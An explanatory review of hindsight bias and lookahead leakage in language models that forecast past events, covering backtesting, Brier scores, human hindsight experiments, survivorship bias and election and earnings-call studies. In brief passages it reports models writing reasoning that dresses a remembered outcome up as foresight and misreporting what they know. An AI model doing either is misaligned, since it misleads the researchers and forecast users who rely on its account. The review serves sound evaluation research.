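# Hindsight bias in language models that forecast past events

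## What it means to forecast an event that has already happened

Hindsight bias in a language model is a shift in its probabilities for a past event towards what actually happened. The cause is post-event text, which is anything written after the outcome was known, such as news reports, histories, encyclopedia articles and commentary. A model asked today who would win the 2022 football World Cup names Argentina with near certainty. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses this question to introduce its method of replaying old prediction markets, and traces the certainty to post-tournament write-ups in the training data. Nobody could have been that certain in November 2022, when Argentina lost a group-stage match to Saudi Arabia and its market price dropped sharply.

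### How the result gets into the model

A developer trains a language model by running it over a large amount of text and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts the next word well. Text about the 2022 World Cup final contains the word "Argentina" in predictable places, so a model that predicts such text well has in effect stored the result. Training on a preview from before the tournament and on a history from after it adjusts the same weights, and no setting turns off what the model learned about events after a given date.

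The training text as a whole does have a date, the training cutoff, after which it contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. The cutoff is less sharp than a single date suggests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Haiku 4.5 that date is February 2025, while the training data runs to July 2025. The model may know the outcomes of some events in the five months between but not others.

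### Why researchers test on the past at all

The cleanest way to test a forecaster is to ask about events whose outcomes are not yet known, wait, and score the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this the gold standard and notes that it can take months or years, which is too slow for comparing new models as they come out. So researchers backtest by picking a forecast date in the past, running the forecaster as if the outcome were still unknown, and scoring it at once.

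Backtesting comes from finance, where it works well for simple rules. *Backtesting with LLMs*, by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, gives the example of a rule that a company is undervalued if its market value is less than ten times last year's earnings. An analyst can test that rule on decades of old prices because the rule contains no information about what happened later. No one backtests human traders, since a trader who knows the result of the 2016 Brexit vote cannot say what they would have done before it. A language model is more like the trader than the rule, because its training data may include the outcome.

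The training cutoff leaves only a short period of past events on which a model can be tested fairly. FutureSearch uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a cutoff of July 2025, and can fairly ask it who would win the New York mayoral election of November 2025. The same question would not be a fair test of Claude Fable 5, because its training data extends past the election. The period is shortest for the newest models, which people most want to test. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with training data up to June, so roughly two months of events before its release were missing from that data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for that model. A researcher who wants a thousand settled questions, or a question that took two years to settle, has to use questions from before these cutoffs or test an older and weaker model.

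### Being right and being justified

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. In a hypothetical case, a careful forecaster gives Argentina a 15% chance before the tournament. Argentina won, so the forecast scores (0.15 − 1)² = 0.72, far worse than the 0.25 from assigning 50% to every event. A model that recalls the final and assigns 100% scores 0.

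Researchers usually average the score over many questions and often report calibration alongside it. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A model that recalls every result is perfectly calibrated, since every event it gives a 100% chance did happen.

A backtest can serve two purposes. It can measure how often a forecaster is right, which helps readers judge how far to trust it on future events. It can also estimate the contemporary probability, which is the probability supported by the evidence available on the forecast date and can't be determined from the outcome alone. A historian needs the contemporary probability to judge whether a government should have seen a war coming, and an investor needs it to judge whether a past bet was sensible.

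Some algebra shows how the two are related. Let *p* be the contemporary probability and *q* the probability that the forecaster states. If events of this kind happen at the rate *p*, the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is the penalty for departing from the justified probability *p*, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. The term *p*(1 − *p*), about 0.13 for a 15% chance, is uncertainty that nobody could have removed on the forecast date. Over many questions, a forecaster using only the evidence available on that date can score better than that only by luck, whereas a model with leaked outcomes can do so by using them.

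A small amount of leakage improves the score disproportionately, because the score squares the error. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leaked forecast as a blend of the honest forecast and the outcome. Moving the 15% forecast halfway towards certainty, to 57.5%, lowers the score from 0.72 to 0.18, which is three quarters of the improvement that full recall would bring.

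Even without leakage, a forecaster can score well with probabilities that were not justified. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 answering many questions about American politics in 2025, when the presidential election is still a coin toss. The forecaster could pick a winner and answer every other question as if that candidate had won. This strategy fails completely half the time and produces excellent results the other half, which gives it a much better chance of topping a ranking than honest probabilities have.

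Researchers also cannot look up how probable an event was at the time. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff raised this difficulty in 1975, using the chance of a thermonuclear war in the 1960s as his example. He noted that an estimate of 7% or 98.6% cannot be proved wrong, and that only 100% is known to be wrong, because no such war occurred. Researchers therefore use a substitute, such as a poll-based forecast published that day or the price on a prediction market, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event occurs. Ye and colleagues score each forecast against both the outcome and the market price. The price is itself a human forecast and can be wrong, but the traders who set it did not know the outcome.

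Zhang and Stadie show why comparing a model's performance on events before and after its cutoff is a misleading test for leakage. In their account, a backtest score mixes skill, leakage and recency, which is the legitimate advantage a model has on periods close to its cutoff because its training text covers them more densely. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the training data could not have contained the answers. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, a pattern an auditor would read as leakage.

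### Hindsight bias in people

Psychologists measured hindsight bias in people long before language models existed. In the founding experiment, reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Others described a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in therapy. Each passage was followed by four possible outcomes, and the students assigned a probability to each outcome.

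Fischhoff randomly assigned the students to five groups. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four also read a sentence stating a different outcome as fact, so three of those four groups read something false.

Students who read no ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, compared with 57.2% among those who read that the British had won. False endings had an effect too, and a reported Gurkha victory raised the probability students gave that outcome from 21.3% to 38.4%. Across all versions of the experiment, the reported outcome received a higher probability in each of 24 such comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Fischhoff called the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable "creeping determinism".

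The ending also changed which facts seemed relevant. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read that the British won rated this detail 5.78 out of 7 for relevance, while those who read no ending rated it 4.28.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points too high. Later researchers have mostly tried to repeat this second experiment, with mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues, found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran a preregistered replication with 431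 people in Brazil and found no significant difference; pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12.

The wider literature is less divided. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective, reports that the bias appears in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings and that warning people about it has no discernible effect. The bias seems well established, but its size in Fischhoff's set-up is less certain.

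### Where the comparison with people holds, and where it breaks

Psychologists study the bias in two ways, and the difference matters for models. In the memory design, people make a forecast, learn the outcome, and then try to recall their forecast. In a 1972 study that Fischhoff describes, subjects estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had occurred. In the hypothetical design, which Fischhoff used with his passages, people learn the outcome without having made a forecast, then estimate what they would have thought if they hadn't known it.

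*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) reports a study of 90 people in which knowing an outcome went with higher estimates of its probability, whether people learned it before or after their first estimate. Those who had not seen the outcome put its probability at 49.8%, while those who saw it at the start put it at 58.9%. When the first group later learned the outcome, their estimate rose to 62.8%.

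A model trained in 2026 made no forecast in November 2022, so it has none to misremember. Its situation closely resembles that of a participant in the hypothetical design. Both have information about the outcome, are asked for a judgment without it, and give answers that lean towards what happened.

The similarity is weaker in other respects. Only 2.1% of Fischhoff's informed students said the reported outcome was certain, while a model asked about a famous event can come close to certainty. Fischhoff also had a comparison group that read the same passage without the ending. Commercial models lack an equivalent comparison, which would require the same model trained on the same text with everything after the forecast date removed.

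People may also be better at setting an outcome aside than the older experiments suggest. When Salmen and colleagues showed participants the same scenario again with the outcome removed from the page, the average estimate fell from 58.9% to 49.2%, about the same as uninformed people's estimate. A model can set a fact aside more completely if the fact is in its prompt, the text that a user gives it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, point out that a fresh copy of the model can answer the same prompt with the fact deleted, which no person can do. This works only for facts in the prompt, because if a model learned the World Cup result in training, a fresh copy will know it too.

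### Three routes for later information

Leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date gets into a forecast. This information can enter through the wording of the task, documents the model retrieves, or the model's weights. In finance and economics, relying on such information is usually called lookahead bias.

The least obvious way a question can reveal its answer is through its wording. Paleka and colleagues explain this with a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet know that it was no. Some real questions have the same flaw. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a forecaster who realises that the question is part of a backtest run in 2025 can deduce that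 she did not. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used set.

Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event contain a different clue. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. The instructions a company places before every conversation can also reveal later events. Anthropic's instructions for its chat service reportedly stated that Donald Trump was inaugurated on 20 January 2025, though the model's cutoff was November 2024.

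If a forecaster can search the web, the documents it retrieves can reveal the outcome. Paleka and colleagues limited a search to January through September 2024 and got a page, supposedly from January, that highlighted the Nobel Peace Prize awarded to Nihon Hidankyo that October. Even when the pages are old, their ranking can reveal later events. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 ranked pages about American politics near the top, although the date became associated with politics only in 2021.

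The World Cup answer came from the model's weights, and a stated cutoff does not reliably rule out knowledge of later events. OpenAI's documentation gives October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o. But when Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it gave 15 November 2023 as the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. They caution that the model could have guessed the day, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October.

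Hindsight can affect a model's forecast even if the question itself never appears in the training text. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to a common cause, since later events determine the outcome and also shape what people write between the forecast date and the training cutoff. For example, a model trained on text from 2024 and asked whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023 may have memorised the official answer. Or it may have seen only reports of layoffs, budget speeches and worried editorials from the following year, which can shift its forecast without stating the result.

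## Why text written after an event favours the outcome that occurred

Before the 2022 World Cup, sportswriters discussed the chances of many teams. Since the final, they have written far more about Argentina than about the teams it beat. A model trained on this text learns from a record that favours the winner. This bias builds up in four steps: writers state the result, they give the winner more coverage than the losers, they explain earlier events as leading up to the result, and archives preserve the old documents that later seemed important. The first step is close to certain, but the evidence for the other three is partial, and some of it is only argument.

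### Writers repeat the result

The score of a final appears in the match report, in the next day's columns and in later profiles of the players. Each repetition is one more sentence that the model learns to predict in training. Repetition is common even within a single article. For *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), trained annotators labelled passages likely to bias a reader in 50 English news articles. In 45 of the 50, the writer made the same claim at least twice. The annotators counted claims of every kind, so the figure measures repetition in general rather than repetition of outcomes.

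Models store facts about the past. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a benchmark for financial backtesting, GPT-5 answered 76% of the factual questions correctly and the older GPT-4o answered 50%, compared with about 27% for guessing. A result repeated in thousands of documents probably influences a forecast more than a result reported once, but this is still an inference.

### The winner gets the coverage

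Some of the imbalance is in text that never mentions the result. When a start-up becomes a giant, journalists go back and write about its first office and first customers, but few people write about those of its bankrupt rivals. A developer who removed every document about the later years would still leave these histories in, because they describe the early years even though they were written much later.

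Finance researchers call a version of this problem survivorship bias, the error of studying only the firms that lasted. In *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that it affects training text as well as market data. The press follows corporate activity and investors' attention, so it writes less about firms that fail or quietly leave the market.

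Suppose 100 firms try the same risky strategy and 20 survive. If journalists write ten articles about each survivor's strategy and one about each failed firm's, they will produce 200 articles about success and 80 about failure. About 71% of the articles would then be about firms that succeeded, even though only 20% of the firms did.

A careful reader would allow for failures that the text leaves out. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 20 models did this. Each model was told that between 90% and 95% of successful cases had a certain trait, and was asked how important the trait was for telling good cases from bad. A comparison version added that the bad cases had the trait about as often, which makes it nearly useless for this purpose. The models tended to rate the trait as more important when the prompt left out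 the failures. The average bias score was 0.41, where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. Because the test put the numbers in the prompt, it is only indirect evidence of what happens when failures are missing from the training text.

Some evidence suggests that the imbalance affects models' judgments. Kong and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2025), who found that models tend to favour the stocks of large companies when the evidence conflicts, and Dimino and colleagues (2025), who found that a firm's size raises a model's confidence. But size is only a rough measure of survival, and a preference for large companies could have other causes.

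The same gap can make the problem hard to detect in testing. If researchers write their questions from later news, few will concern firms that went under, the cases where a model that leans towards survivors would do worst. Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 26.8% mentioned lookahead bias, and only two (1.2%) mentioned survivorship bias.

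### Writers who know the ending explain it

A writer who knows that Argentina won the 2022 World Cup can present its early defeat by Saudi Arabia as the shock that united the team. If Argentina had been eliminated a week later, the same defeat would have been described as the first sign of trouble. Similarly, the students in Fischhoff's study judged different details relevant depending on which ending they had read.

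Fettach and De Bie counted how often hindsight framing appears in their 50 articles. Their annotators marked it wherever a writer presented a known outcome as having been obvious beforehand, and so understated the uncertainty at the time. In the codebook's invented example, a writer says a policy's failure was "obvious from the beginning". The writer could acceptably report that analysts disagreed when the policy began and that the critics turned out to be right.

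In the final labels, 11 of the 50 articles contained hindsight framing. In 16, the writer linked two events without good grounds, for instance by blaming a new mayor for a rise in crime the day after the mayor took office. The articles covered contentious subjects such as migration and the war in Ukraine, and came from a collection that other researchers had labelled for persuasion techniques. Ordinary news may contain less of both.

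That such passages bias a model's forecasts is an inference. A model trained on many accounts in which layoffs "led to" a recession may learn to associate layoffs with recession more strongly than the facts justified. It could then lean towards predicting a recession when asked only about the layoffs, even without recalling that one took place. Fettach and De Bie did not train a model on their articles to check this, and they note that their labels do not measure effects on human readers either.

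Models may also add explanations of their own. Kong and colleagues describe "narrative bias", in which a model joins scattered and conflicting signals into one tidy causal story. They cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that a model's written reasoning can justify an answer after the fact. A model that has learned the result can therefore argue for it using only facts from before the forecast date, and the argument will look like foresight.

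### Archives keep what later mattered

Documents written before an event can still favour the outcome that occurred, because the outcome can affect which ones are kept and digitised. Removing everything written afterwards would deal with repeated results, lopsided coverage and retold causes, but not with this selection. For example, two candidates in a local election in 1900 might each leave a box of letters. If one later becomes president, a library might catalogue and scan only that candidate's letters. A model trained on them would see the future president's name far more often than the rival's, even though every letter predates the presidency and none mentions it.

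Owain Evans, who proposed training models only on old text in the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, calls this "a shadow of the future on past data". Evans thinks leakage can be made very low but not eliminated. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, report a related warning from Ahmad, whose work featured at a workshop they organised in Zurich. Ahmad argues that the unequal survival of archives, unequal digitisation and the dominance of some languages shape any model trained on historical text. This concern is mainly about whose past gets preserved, which overlaps with who won but is a different question.

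Search engines apply a similar filter to recent documents. Kong and colleagues point out that rankings draw on clicks, links and later judgements of importance, none of which existed on the forecast date. They also cite Alur and colleagues (2025), who note that many documents change over time but keep their original publication date. Paleka and colleagues demonstrated the ranking problem with their "jan 6" search. The case for libraries and archives rests on argument, without an estimate of how many percentage points the selection adds to a forecast.

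### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from any real model. Three candidates stand in an election. Text from before the vote supports a 30% chance for A, 40% for B and 30% for C. A wins, and everything written afterwards points to A. Let *w* be the weight that post-event text gets in the model's answer. The model's probability for each candidate is then

*p* = (1 − *w*) × pre-event share + *w* × (1 for the winner, 0 for the others).

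With *w* = 0.5, A gets half of 30% plus half of 100%, which is 65%. B falls to 20% and C to 15%. The table also shows other weights. The Brier score is for the statement "A wins", and the last column gives the distance between the model's probability for A and the contemporary probability of 30%.

| Weight of post-event text | A | B | C | Brier score | Distance from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
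| 0 | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.49 | 0 points |
| 0.25 | 47.5% | 30% | 22.5% | 0.276 | 17.5 points |
| 0.5 | 65% | 20% | 15% | 0.1225 | 35 points |
| 0.75 | 82.5% | 10% | 7.5% | 0.031 | 52.5 points |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 70 points |

As *w* rises from 0 to 0.5, the backtest score improves from 0.49 to 0.1225, while the distance from the contemporary probability grows from 0 to 35 points. A researcher who looks only at the score would conclude that the model had become a much better forecaster, even though a historian who asked it how likely A's victory had seemed would get an answer more than twice the contemporary probability.

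A small amount of post-event text is enough to change the favourite. B led before the vote, but A overtakes B once *w* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Anyone who asked the model only for its pick would then see it correctly predict an upset.

Suppose instead that B had won, with the same evidence beforehand. At *w* = 0.5 the model would now give A 15%. The forecast for A is therefore 65% in one history and 15% in the other, and the 50-point gap equals *w*. A forecast without hindsight would be the same in both, since nothing known on the forecast date differs between them. Fischhoff could make this comparison by giving different students different endings, but real events provide only one history to train on.

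The formula is cruder than a real model in at least two ways. Models do not average documents, and a question phrased like a pre-election preview may lead a model to draw more on previews than on histories. Later writing also does not always treat the result as a certainty. The 2022 World Cup final went to a penalty shoot-out, and an honest account of it shows how easily France could have won. Both points would make the effective *w* smaller than the volume of later text suggests.

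### When the distortion is large

In the formula, the winner's probability rises by *w* × (1 − *s*), where *s* is its pre-event share. The distortion is therefore large when people wrote a lot about the event afterwards and the result was a surprise. At *w* = 0.5, a winner that started at 5% rises 47.5 points to 52.5%, while one that started at 90% rises only 5 points to 95%.

Obscure events leave little text to learn from. If a council by-election gets two paragraphs in a local paper, *w* might be 0.05, and the winner's probability would rise only from 30% beforehand to 33.5%. The subject also matters, since some fields leave a much fuller written record than others.

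Surprising events probably get more coverage, because they give people more to explain. If so, the distortion is worst for crashes, upsets and sudden wars, which are also the events where people most want to know what was foreseeable. Expected results do little harm by comparison, but leakage is hard to detect in them because the Brier score for the 90% favourite improves only from 0.01 to 0.0025.

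### An outcome in the prompt and an outcome in the weights

A researcher who spots an event's outcome in the prompt, either in the question's wording or in a retrieved document, can delete it and run the same model again. But this doesn't remove an outcome stored in the model's weights. Göttlich and colleagues write that commercial models "cannot forget" and that no prompt can fully remove the hindsight.

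Asking a model what it knows is also unreliable. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, GPT-5 reported knowing 38% of the facts but answered twice that share correctly, and GPT-4o reported knowing 20% but answered 50% correctly. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models reported knowing about 70% but answered only 36% to 37% correctly. A researcher who dropped only the questions GPT-5 reported knowing would therefore keep many that it could answer from memory.

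Early tests of hindsight bias in language models put the outcome in the prompt. Malberg and colleagues included one in their 2024 study, which covered 30 biases with 30,000 test cases involving management decisions. In each hindsight case, they described a quantity and independent evaluators' estimate of it, then asked the model to assess the estimate on a scale from 0% to 100%. A second version added the true value, which the evaluators had not known. The researchers counted a shift in the model's answer towards the true value as hindsight bias.

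The average score across the 20 models was 0.33, compared with 0.01 for a program that answered at random. Every model scored above zero, but scores varied widely, even within one family. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest score, 0.53, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had one of the lowest, 0.17. A small Llama model had the lowest, 0.12, but it failed to choose an option in a third of all cases in the study, so its score may reflect difficulty with the task more than resistance to hindsight bias. A model could also have interpreted the question as being about how accurate the estimate turned out to be, in which case it would be correct to use the true value.

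The models are old, so these scores are now mostly of historical interest. They also measure something narrower than hindsight about real events, because the researchers made up the cases and the true value appeared only in the prompt.

### Asking a copy that never saw the fact

Christian and Mazor proposed asking a fresh copy of the model that has not seen the biasing fact. This method, which they call self-blinding, works when the fact is in the prompt. They tested it on race and gender instead of outcomes, using 65 yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision came in eight versions that varied the person's race and gender, plus one that mentioned neither.

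Each answer was measured in log-odds, a scale on which 0 means "yes" and "no" are equally likely and 1.34 means about a 79% chance of "yes". Adding race and gender moved the answers by an average of 1.34 for a small Qwen model and 3.85 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Telling the models to disregard the information made this worse. With an instruction to ignore race and gender, the average distance from the blinded answer rose to 2.49 for Qwen and 4.64 for GPT-4.1. Asking the models what they would have decided if they hadn't known raised the distances to 5.46 and 9.24. The instructions did shrink some of the average differences between groups, so a check of those averages alone could have missed that the individual answers had moved further from the blinded ones.

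Christian and Mazor also placed a redacted version of the case in the same conversation and told the model to consider only that version. The answers were even further from the blinded ones than with no instruction. Providing an answer from a copy of the model that had not been given the details did help. Both models mostly adopted the copy's answer, and the differences between groups were no longer significant.

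The method works only if someone removes the fact completely. When the models wrote their own redacted prompts, they often failed to do this. After being told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of its requests to the copy, and Qwen did so in 78%. A forecasting prompt can reveal the outcome in a similar way, for example by calling someone "President" before the election that made them president.

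For the Malberg test, self-blinding would be a complete cure, but it would not help with a World Cup result stored in the weights.

### Whether models notice hindsight in the news

Fettach and De Bie's results suggest that a developer who used a model to find and remove hindsight framing in training text or retrieved articles would miss much of it. They gave six models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, one-line definitions of nine kinds of bias and up to ten annotated example articles, then asked which kinds each of the 50 articles contained.

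Given ten examples, the models flagged hindsight framing in 7.5 articles on average, compared with 11 in the annotators' final labels. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged it in only 1.7. Its F1 score for hindsight framing, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.13, while the other five models scored between 0.42 and 0.62. The models overreported other kinds of bias, so general caution does not explain the low counts. On average, they flagged a negative slant in 39 articles, compared with 23 for the annotators.

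Fettach and De Bie attribute the overreporting to the models responding to surface cues, such as negative words or a quoted expert, whether or not the passage was manipulative. I infer from the definition that hindsight framing may be harder to identify because a reader has to judge how uncertain things were at the time. This fits the annotators' difficulties. They agreed fairly well on which articles contained hindsight framing, but less on which words carried it than for any other category.

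The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which did not get the annotators' full codebook, and 11 articles is a small sample. But even a perfect detector of hindsight framing would leave most of the problem in place, because a neutral report that Argentina won the final still reveals the result.

### How quickly findings about models age

These results all describe particular models, and such results go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited claims on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Most of the claims had stopped holding or become much weaker within 15 months of publication.

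A claim counted as expired if, by September 2026, the trend across models had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. Of the claims, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger. One expired claim came from a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, in which 55% of the citations ChatGPT produced were fake. Recent models given the same prompts rarely invent a citation. Most of the expired claims described failures of ability like this one, while most of those that lasted concerned preferences and judgment.

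Publication delays make the problem worse. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published comparisons of language models, nearly nine in ten of them journal articles, and found that the median model was 474 days (15.6 months) old when the results appeared online. Queen and Zou's study counts its 15 months from publication, so that figure excludes this delay.

The 2024 hindsight scores, and perhaps the self-blinding results for GPT-4.1, may be a poor guide to the models people use now. As models improve, hindsight from their weights is less likely to fade than hindsight from the prompt. A more capable model may be better at ignoring a number in its prompt, but it also tends to know more about the past, as GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o on factual questions suggests.

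## Predicting election winners and pandemic risks from earlier documents

A model that correctly predicts a past event may have remembered the outcome or reasoned well from the evidence, and the answer alone does not show which. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) test for memory by choosing events that nobody could have predicted from the document in the prompt. A model that reliably predicts such events must be using knowledge from after the document was written.

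They applied this test to business risks and to close elections for the US House of Representatives. The business risk test gives clear evidence of leakage. The election test depends on an assumption that is less plausible for the US House than for almost any other elected body.

### The logic of the test

Sarkar and Vafa consider a researcher predicting an outcome from a text, such as an election result from the candidates' biographies. The researcher first fixes the information the forecast may use, called the information set, which here ends on the forecast date. Sarkar and Vafa call any use of information from outside that set information leakage. They reserve the term lookahead bias for leaks that let the model predict something the text and the set could not support.

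They express this by splitting the outcome *Y* into two parts:

*Y* = *μ* + *ε*.

Here *μ* is the best forecast that the permitted information allows, and *ε* is the part of the outcome that this information cannot predict. Because nothing in the information set is correlated with *ε*, a model whose forecasts are correlated with *ε* must have used other information. Sarkar and Vafa define lookahead bias as a nonzero covariance between a model's forecasts and *ε*.

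Researchers can rarely observe *ε*, because they would first need to know the contemporary probability. They can observe it when both candidates are equally likely to win every race, because *μ* is then always 0.5 and all the variation in the results is *ε*. Suppose each party wins half of these races and a forecaster picks each party half the time. If the forecaster is right in a share *a* of races, the covariance is (2*a* − 1)/4, which is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.125 at 75% and 0.25 at 100%.

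The test can reveal that a model uses later information but can't rule it out, because a model that fails to predict coin flips may still use such information in less obvious ways. But the test doesn't require comparing accuracy before and after the training cutoff, a comparison that Zhang and Stadie found misleading.

### Earnings calls from before the pandemic

In an earnings call, executives present their company's results to investors. Sarkar and Vafa randomly chose 1,000 calls from September to November 2019 and gave the first 2,000 characters of each opening speech to Llama 2 70B Chat, a Meta model whose training data ran to July 2023. In the prompt, they named the company and the date, told the model to "consider only information up to and including the earnings call", and asked for the company's potential risks in 2020.

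The term "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers. The World Health Organization introduced that name in February 2020, so the model could not have inferred it from a 2019 call.

In one example, the model read the transcript of a call that the videoconferencing company Zoom held on 5 September 2019. Its answer mentioned the COVID-19 pandemic and competition as "more companies shift to remote work". The remote-work risk is harder to classify as hindsight, because some companies were already making that shift in 2019 and a good analyst might have mentioned it.

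Sarkar and Vafa looked for such indirect leakage by repeating the exercise with 1,000 calls from autumn 2018 and asking about risks in 2019. The last row of the table is the difference between the other two.

| Phrases in the answer | Risks for 2019 | Risks for 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| "pandemic", "disease outbreak" or "supply chain" | 19.7% | 26.6% |
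| "supply chain" without either disease term | 17.5% | 18.6% |

Sarkar and Vafa treat the increase in the second row as a sign that leakage affects the wider range of predicted risks, but most of that increase comes from the disease terms. The share of answers that mentioned supply chains but no disease rose by only 1.1 percentage points, which could easily be chance in samples of this size. The experiment shows that the model leaked knowledge of the pandemic, but it provides much weaker evidence that the model leaked knowledge of the pandemic's consequences.

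The instruction to use only earlier information helped somewhat. When Sarkar and Vafa removed it, "COVID-19" appeared in 12.2% of answers instead of 6.8%. Naming the disease is only the most obvious sign of hindsight, however, and a model that avoids the name could still draw on its knowledge of 2020 when listing risks. Later researchers tested such instructions on a much larger scale. Removing company names from the calls was not reliable either, since GPT-4 could often identify the company. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes the results of masking and similar prompting strategies as mixed.

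### Picking the winners of close elections

For the second application, Sarkar and Vafa collected 732 House races from the five elections between 2014 and 2022. They downloaded biographies of the top two candidates in each race from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics. They instructed the model to use only information from before election day, gave it both biographies, and ended the prompt with an unfinished sentence about which candidate was more likely to win. They used the base version of Llama 2 70B, which continues a text instead of answering questions, so it completed the sentence with a name.

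In close races, the model named the winner 70% to 80% of the time. Sarkar and Vafa used several cut-offs for a close race, with winning margins ranging from 0.5 to 2 percentage points.

Sarkar and Vafa report only a combined accuracy figure for all the election years, though their data would have let them compare 2022 with earlier years. The base model's training text ends in September 2022, two months before that year's House elections, so the model should not have been able to recall those results. If memory explains the model's accuracy, accuracy should be high for 2014 to 2020 and drop for 2022.

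The biographies may also have revealed some of the winners. Ballotpedia updates its pages after elections, and Sarkar and Vafa do not mention using versions saved beforehand. If a biography says that a candidate has been in Congress since the January after the election, the prompt itself contains the result.

### Was the winner really unpredictable?

The outcome of a close election is probably almost as hard to predict as a coin flip. Eggers, Folke and colleagues (2013) found in *On The Validity Of The Regression Discontinuity Design For Estimating Electoral Effects* that even the average of many late polls in close 2012 House races missed the result by about two points. Such polls could not reliably distinguish a candidate who would get 49.9% of the vote from one who would get 50.1%.

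Choosing races by their final margin also makes candidates' biographies much less useful for predicting the winner. Strong incumbents usually win comfortably, which keeps their races out of a sample of close ones. The incumbents who remain had an unusually hard year, which offset much of their advantage.

Sarkar and Vafa cite Eggers and colleagues for the claim that close elections are unpredictable. Eggers and colleagues examined more than 40,000 races in 20 electoral settings, including British councils, Mexican mayors and the German parliament, for an excess of narrow wins by the party that already held the seat. They found a consistent excess only in the US House since the Second World War, the chamber whose elections Sarkar and Vafa used.

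The exception is large. *Elections and the Regression Discontinuity Design* (Caughey and Sekhon, 2011) covers House races from 1942 to 2008. Its counts give the following results for the rule of always picking the party that holds the seat.

| Winning margin | Races | Holding party won |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 320 | 57% |
| Under 1 point | 167 | 64% |
| Under 0.5 points | 85 | 69% |

Other signals predicted the winners of the closest races about as well. *Congressional Quarterly* rated House races each October. It favoured one party in 44 of the races decided by less than half a point, and it was right in 31 of them. When one candidate had clearly more political experience, which is the sort of thing a biography records, that candidate won 70% of the time.

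The estimated size of the leak depends heavily on this baseline. Suppose the model recalled a share *r* of the results and otherwise picked the party holding the seat, which won a share *b* of the races. Its accuracy would be *r* + (1 − *r*)*b*. An accuracy of 75% then implies it recalled half the results if *b* is 50%, about 42% if *b* is 57%, and less than 20% if *b* is 69%.

Eggers and colleagues suspect that the House pattern is due to chance. They tested many settings, so one unusual result is unsurprising, and they found no convincing way for incumbents to control results so precisely. If they are right, the pattern should not have continued into 2014 to 2022, and 50% is the correct baseline. Their House data end in 2010, too early to check whether it continued. Sarkar and Vafa could have checked by applying the incumbency rule to their own races, but they report no such comparison.

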